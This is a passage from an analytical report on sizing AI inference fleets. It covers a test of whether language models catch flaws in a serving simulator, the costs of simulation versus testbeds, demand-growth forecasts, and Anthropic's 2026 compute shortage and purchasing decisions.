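Hwang and colleagues built 29 such pairs of problems. For each pair, they introduced one of seven flaws, such as ignoring shared network connections, into a working simulator based on LLMServingSim. They then found two workloads for which the flawed simulator recommended the same design. The original simulator recommended that design for one workload and a different design for the other. Each language model was given the flawed simulator's code and results, but no warning of a flaw, and chose among four designs. It could then review its answer. Each model attempted every problem three times.

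| Model | Correct when the flaw was harmless | Correct when the flaw changed the answer | Both problems in a pair correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92% | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79% | 93% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77% | 56% | 43% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 94% | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87% | 39% | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | 100% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Always accepting the recommendation | 100% | 0% | 0% |

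The table leaves out six models whose scores on complete pairs were between 6% and 34%. Two models did well, and several others behaved almost as if they always accepted the simulator's output. With the original simulator, all but one of the thirteen scored at least 97%, so the flaw caused nearly all of the difficulty.

The models identified the flaw in 1,238 responses, but about a quarter of those still chose the wrong design. GPT-6.1 Sol found the flaw almost every time, but in 18 responses it then rejected a correct recommendation. Telling models to read the simulator's code and compare it with the system's description had a similar effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the flaw in 166 of 174 responses, up from 112. Its correct answers rose from 34 to 59 of 87 when the flaw changed the right choice, but fell from 76 to 60 when it didn't.

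In the simulation, rejecting a correct recommendation after finding the flaw raised P95 latency by a median of 14% among the eight models for which Hwang and colleagues measured the effect. Sticking with a wrong recommendation raised it by 24%.

These percentages measure agreement with another simulator, not with real machines. Hwang and colleagues also ran four scheduling rules on two A100s, eight times each. One rule had the lowest P95 time to first token in all eight runs, and both versions of the simulator recommended it. The best rule for throughput led the next by roughly 1.5%, and eight runs weren't enough to establish that the lead was real. The hardware test didn't include a case in which overruling a flawed simulator led to a better system. By design, the pairs also give harmless and harmful flaws equal weight, and nobody knows how often real flaws change a planner's decision.

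### Time, cost and the questions each method suits

The methods differ enormously in how long they take to assess one configuration. Guhathakurta and colleagues measured the times for the estimators and simulators in the table. The testbed figure is for 10,000 requests to Llama-2-70B at 10 a second, and excludes the time to obtain the GPUs and load the model.

| Method | Time per configuration | Real GPU time needed | Questions it suits |
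|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-form estimate (LLM-Optimizer) | 0.1 seconds | None | The most a chip or the world's fleet could produce |
| Queueing formula (inference-fleet-sim) | Thousands of fleets in milliseconds | None, if step times are known | How many GPUs steady traffic needs |
| Steady-state estimate (AIConfigurator) | 2.1 seconds | Timings for each type of chip | How to divide a model among chips |
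| Discrete-event simulation (BLIS) | 5.7 seconds | 15 server runs, once | Batch limits, routing, bursts and slowest requests |
| Emulation with a jumping clock (Revati) | 1 to 4 minutes | Timings for each type of chip | New versions of the serving software |
| Emulation in real time (LLM-Emu) | As long as the real test | 3.5 to 4.5 hours per set-up | How live software reacts to load |
| Testbed | 18 minutes at one request rate | Every GPU in the deployment | Real step times, and confirming a final choice |

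The Revati figure applies its reported speed-up of 5 to 17 times to the 18-minute test.

A careful test takes much longer than 18 minutes, because the planner has to try several request rates and collect enough slow requests to estimate the P99. Agrawal and colleagues estimate two to four hours for each configuration. Testing 100 configurations on 64 GPUs would take 12,800 to 25,600 GPU-hours and cost $32,000 to $179,200. NVIDIA similarly notes that one realistic experiment on a large model can tie up many GPUs or several servers.

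Small deployments are much cheaper to test. Testing BLIS's 420 configurations for 18 minutes each on four to eight GPUs would take 126 hours and cost roughly $1,600 to $3,200 at the prices Guhathakurta and colleagues used. A company with a spare server could do this with some inconvenience. The case for simulation is stronger when one replica fills a rack of 72 chips, or when the planner wants to compare hundreds of routing rules on several kinds of traffic.

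NVIDIA recommends searching widely with simulation, then using a live deployment with simulated engines where the surrounding software matters, and finally testing the shortlist on real GPUs. llm-d likewise treats runs on a GPU cluster as the only reliable confirmation and simulation as a faster way to find candidates. The eight deployments in the Llama-2-70B test used 40 GPUs in total for at most half an hour, or about $64 of GPU time. By comparison, running eight GPUs where four would do costs an extra $12.80 an hour, or about $112,000 a year.

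## Forecasting growth and deciding how much capacity to buy

Every method so far sizes a fleet for traffic that the planner can already describe. A developer that orders chips 12 to 18 months ahead also has to forecast the traffic. If the plan assumes fivefold growth and usage grows tenfold, the fleet will be half the size it should be, even if the simulator is accurate.

### When demand would overtake supply

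Epoch AI argues that a shortage is near because demand is growing faster than capacity. The world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, in line with the total arithmetic speed of AI chips. Memory bandwidth grows faster, at 4.1-fold a year, so arithmetic is the limit in the long run. Demand has grown about tenfold a year, judging by the number of tokens processed by Google and by all providers combined.

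If capacity is now R times demand, then after t years capacity will be R × 3.4^t and demand 10^t, both in units of today's demand. They are equal when

t = ln(R) ÷ ln(10 ÷ 3.4)

The answer depends heavily on R, and the estimates from earlier sections give very different values for it.

| R | What it compares | Crossing if demand grows 10× a year | Crossing if demand grows 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
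| 36 | All providers' tokens, 8,000-token prompts | 3.3 years | 9.3 years |
| 17 | Engineers at Meta's average use, 128,000-token prompts | 2.6 years | 7.3 years |
| 1.5 | Engineers at Apple's spending limit, 25,000-token prompts | 4.5 months | 13 months |
| 0.125 | The same engineers, but capacity for 128,000-token prompts | 1.9 years ago | 5.4 years ago |

The chip totals are for the end of 2025. Counting from then, the middle column corresponds to dates from early 2024 to spring 2029. The last row is the least reliable because its demand and capacity figures assume different prompt lengths.

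The third row also compares demand from spring 2026 with capacity from the end of 2025. By that spring, capacity would already have been about 1.7 times as large. Correcting for this raises R to 2.5 and moves the crossing from May 2026 to about March 2027.

The formula uses the logarithm of R, so even a large error in R moves the crossing date fairly little. With demand growing tenfold, halving R brings the crossing forward by about eight months. Measured racks produced about a quarter of the output that Epoch AI assumed, which brings the crossing forward by 15 months. The chips Epoch AI counted provide only about 40% of the world's AI arithmetic, and including the rest at the same efficiency would push the crossing back by 10 months. If only half of all chips serve users, that brings the crossing forward by eight months. Together these corrections cut R from 36 to about 11 and the wait from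 3.3 years to 2.2.

### Problems with the growth rates

The tenfold rate may already be out of date. Google's published total grew about 4.7-fold a year between October 2025 and May 2026, and its API traffic grew about 4.6-fold in the year to October 2026. OpenAI's API traffic grew faster, at about ninefold a year between October 2025 and March 2026.

But the slower figures may partly measure supply. Suppose customers want 100 tokens this year and 1,000 next year, while capacity grows from 150 to 510. Demand grows tenfold, but the provider's count rises only from 100 to 510 because almost half of next year's demand goes unserved. Judging by the count alone, demand would seem to have grown about fivefold and supply to have kept up with it. Once a provider is short of capacity, as Google and Anthropic were in 2026, its token counts are a poor measure of demand.

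Tokens can grow much faster than the compute needed to serve them when usage shifts to models that need less compute. If a provider's tokens grow tenfold and 70% of them move to a model that needs a tenth of the compute, the compute needed grows only 3.7-fold, barely faster than supply. Compute sometimes grows faster than tokens instead, because agents send longer prompts and often use the largest models. Epoch AI acknowledges that it doesn't know the mix of models.

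Part of the growth is also a response to falling prices. GPT-4o cost four to six times less than GPT-4 did at launch, according to Epoch AI. If halving the price doubles usage, a year with tenfold growth and a 50% price cut would have seen only fivefold growth at a constant price. Rising prices also limit how bad a shortage can get. Epoch AI expects tokens from the largest models to become more expensive, while everyday users move to smaller models that keep improving. A crossing date is therefore better read as the time when large models stop getting cheaper, rather than when services fail. Large models had not clearly stopped getting cheaper by September 2026, when Anthropic said Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less per task than Opus 5, as Tom's Hardware reported. Anthropic attributed the cut to both a lower price and better efficiency.

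The 3.4-fold rate for capacity does not include software improvements. If better software doubled each chip's output every year, capacity would grow 6.8-fold a year. This would delay the crossing exactly as much as if demand grew fivefold instead of tenfold. Greater efficiency can also increase demand, because cheaper tokens make new uses worthwhile.

### Anthropic's forecast for 2026

At a developer conference in May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for anything from slight growth to tenfold growth a year, as quoted in CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth*. Revenue and usage instead grew at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter.

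Some reports made the miss look much larger than it was. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, has the error in the title, and a chart caption in VentureBeat puts growth at eight times the company's forecast. An annualised rate shows what would happen if the quarter's growth continued for a year. For a single quarter,

actual growth = 80^(1/4) ≈ 3.0

planned growth, at most = 10^(1/4) ≈ 1.8

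At the end of March, revenue was therefore about 1.7 times the top of the plan. The monthly figures are consistent with this: Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and three times that is $27 billion, which is between the $19 billion that VentureBeat gives for March and the $30 billion for April.

The same growth did not last all year, so the gap did not reach eightfold. The table compares Anthropic's quarterly revenue with a path that grows tenfold a year. The path starts from $2.1 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025, which is that year's $4.6 billion minus the revenue from the first three quarters.

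| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth over the quarter before | Annualised | Tenfold path | Revenue ÷ path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | 2.3× | 28× | $3.7 billion | 1.3 |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 2.4× | 36× | $6.5 billion | 1.8 |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 1.5× | 4.6× | $11.6 billion | 1.5 |

The first quarter's 28-fold rate is lower than Amodei's 80-fold rate because quarterly revenue is a total for three months, while Amodei probably compared the end of the quarter with its start.

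Chip orders have to account for growth over the whole lead time. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $1 billion in December 2024. At tenfold annual growth, it would have reached $18 billion by the end of March 2026, 15 months later. It reached about $27 billion, which is 14-fold annual growth. Anyone who ordered chips on the tenfold forecast would have needed 1.5 times as many as they bought.

Revenue is an imperfect measure of how many chips Anthropic was short. Tom's Hardware calculated that revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, so serving 1.7 times the revenue may have needed far less than 1.7 times the chips. But revenue also leaves out the customers Anthropic turned away. The company could have served more of them by taking chips from research, but the share of its compute bill that went to paying customers fell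 during this period.

### How much to order

Amodei had described the decision three months earlier, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He put the lead time for a data centre at one to two years, and said that a company that orders for tenfold annual growth goes bankrupt if the growth comes a year late or is only fivefold.

The newsvendor formula is the standard way to analyse such a choice. It is named after a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's copies before knowing how many people will want one. Let u be the profit a company misses for each unit of capacity it lacks, and o the money it loses on each unit that stands idle. One more unit is worth ordering as long as the chance of needing it, times u, exceeds the chance of not needing it, times o. The best order is therefore the one where

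chance that demand is no more than the order = u ÷ (u + o)

In a simplified example from Amodei, $50 billion of serving compute supports $150 billion of revenue. Each missing dollar of compute costs the company $2 of profit, and each idle dollar costs $1, so the company should buy enough compute to have a 2/3 chance of meeting demand. Suppose the median forecast for next year is fivefold growth, with a 10% chance of less than 2.5-fold and a 10% chance of more than tenfold. If the forecast is log-normal, the company should order enough for 6.3-fold growth.

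Even if those odds are right, a company that follows this rule will run short one year in three, so some shortages result from sensible decisions. Amodei told Patel in February that Anthropic's purchases "won't capture the full 10x a year".

If the price of tokens halves and costs stay the same, the ratio falls to 1/3 and the best order falls to enough capacity for fourfold growth. The best order is larger if idle chips have another use. At the original price, if chips that no customer needs can do research worth half their cost, the ratio is 80% and the best order is enough capacity for 7.9-fold growth.

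However, the formula maximises average profit and gives no extra weight to a loss the company can't survive. Amodei's example started from revenue of $10 billion a year at the beginning of 2026, which would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it grew tenfold each year. The table shows annual profit at that point, assuming the company spends as much on research compute as on serving. Total compute then costs two-thirds of the revenue it was bought to support.

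| Capacity ordered for revenue of | Compute bill | Profit if revenue could reach $1 trillion | Profit if growth is fivefold a year | Profit if tenfold growth comes a year late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $667 billion | $333 billion | −$417 billion | −$567 billion |
| $300 billion | $200 billion | $100 billion | $50 billion | −$100 billion |
| $100 billion | $67 billion | $33 billion | $33 billion | $33 billion |

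The largest order makes the most profit if everything goes well but bankrupts the company otherwise. Amodei also said that a company that had bought $1 trillion of compute would go bankrupt if its revenue were $800 billion. That is true only if compute costs as much as the revenue it supports. At the cost in the table, the company would still make $133 billion. The warning about a year's delay holds at either cost.

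Companies with other sources of income can take more risk. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, notes that Amazon planned $200 billion of capital spending for 2026 and Alphabet up to $185 billion.

A company can also cover part of its demand with short-term rentals, which cost more but can stop when demand falls. If such rentals are always available, running short no longer means losing the customer. It means paying the difference between the two prices, and the ratio becomes

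(short-term price − long-term price) ÷ short-term price

If short-term compute costs 50% more, the ratio is 1/3, so the company should order less than its median forecast on long contracts and rent the rest as needed. If short-term compute costs twice as much, the ratio is 1/2, so the company should order its median forecast. Renting as needed works only while someone has spare chips, and there may be none when all AI companies are short at once.

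### How Anthropic covered the shortage

Anthropic first responded by limiting usage. It reduced subscribers' quotas at peak hours and, according to Epoch AI, offered incentives to use its models at other times. These measures help only while the fleet has spare capacity at quieter hours.

Suppose a fleet can serve 100 units an hour, and customers want 120 in each of eight busy hours and 60 in each of the other sixteen. They want 1,920 units a day and the fleet can serve 2,400, so moving 160 units out of the busy hours removes the shortage. But if demand grows by more than 25%, it exceeds the fleet's daily capacity, and rescheduling can no longer remove the shortage. Demand growing tenfold a year reaches that point in about five weeks. Higher peak prices would run into the same limit, although they would also discourage some use altogether.

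Quotas may also have driven customers away. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some users said they were cancelling their subscriptions, but three software bugs were making Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, perform worse at the same time, so the complaints may not be due to the shortage alone.

In May 2026 Anthropic rented all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 MW of power. Even if every chip were only an H100, that would equal nearly half of the roughly 480,000 H100 equivalents Anthropic had for serving at the end of 2025. Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour usage limits for paid plans and ended the peak-hour reductions for Pro and Max subscribers. According to VentureBeat, the chips were available because xAI's own chatbot had not attracted enough users to need them. xAI had bought too much capacity, and the rental recovered some of the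 cost.

Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, which now owns xAI, $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 1 and its successor, according to SpaceX's stock-market filing (quoted in Willison, 2026). Either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic can leave if demand falls, but it could also lose the chips when it needs them. Tom's Hardware reports that the fee rises to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery and that the right to cancel begins only after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. After that, Anthropic could waste at most about $9 billion, or three months' fees. By contrast, it must pay Google at least $114.5 billion by 2033, however little it uses.

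Flexible capacity can be expensive. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter, about half of its compute bill. The filing says this compute costs "significantly more" than compute under long contracts but gives no figure. If it cost 50% more, long contracts would have provided the same capacity for $3.3 billion. The extra $1.7 billion would be about three times the quarter's operating loss, although a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations also contributed to that loss.

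### Supply and demand in late 2026

Companies that sell computing power still describe a shortage. Thoelcke (2026), in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, reports that in November, firms renting out chips had customers lined up for years, even as analysts lowered their forecasts of AI construction. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*, the chipmaker AMD said demand exceeded supply, and the memory maker Micron had already contracted more than 75% of its deliveries for fiscal 2027.

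Order books can exaggerate demand, though. The same article reports a warning from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that several chipmakers may be counting on the same orders from a few large AI companies. If three suppliers each expand to meet one customer's entire need, together they will add three times the capacity that customer needs. Altman still thought that supply was behind demand in the short term.

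Supply may also grow more slowly than it has. Mint's *2 things that could hit the brakes on the AI boom* argues that capital and politics now limit construction more than equipment and energy do. Some smaller cloud companies were struggling to raise money, and American voters were turning against new data centres. If demand grew fivefold a year and capacity grew 2.5-fold instead of 3.4-fold, an R of 1.5 would last seven months instead of 13.

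The evidence on demand is harder to interpret because sources disagree about why Anthropic's revenue growth slowed. Growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Price cuts and discounts explain little of the drop, since they reduced revenue by about $600 million and growth would have been about 52% without them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* suggests that demand for Claude Code and other products may be nearing saturation. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, instead attributes the slowdown to stronger competing models and perhaps a seasonal dip, and expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. The shortage may also have held revenue back. Anthropic had more demand in the third quarter than its ordered capacity could serve,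 according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, which is hard to reconcile with saturation.

Anthropic has meanwhile ordered capacity on the assumption that growth will continue. Its commitments total about $895 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within 12 months. The $70 billion is roughly a year's revenue at the third quarter's pace, though the company also had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave at little or no notice, and that the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue in June. It now offers discounts to customers who commit to multi-year minimums, which makes its demand easier to forecast.

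Tom's Hardware estimated from the October filing that Anthropic's largest compute deals would cost about $103 billion a year on average once delivered. To keep earning $2.08 for each dollar it spends on compute, Anthropic would need revenue of about $214 billion a year, or 3.2 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. That would take nine months if revenue grew 47% a quarter, or about two years at 15%.
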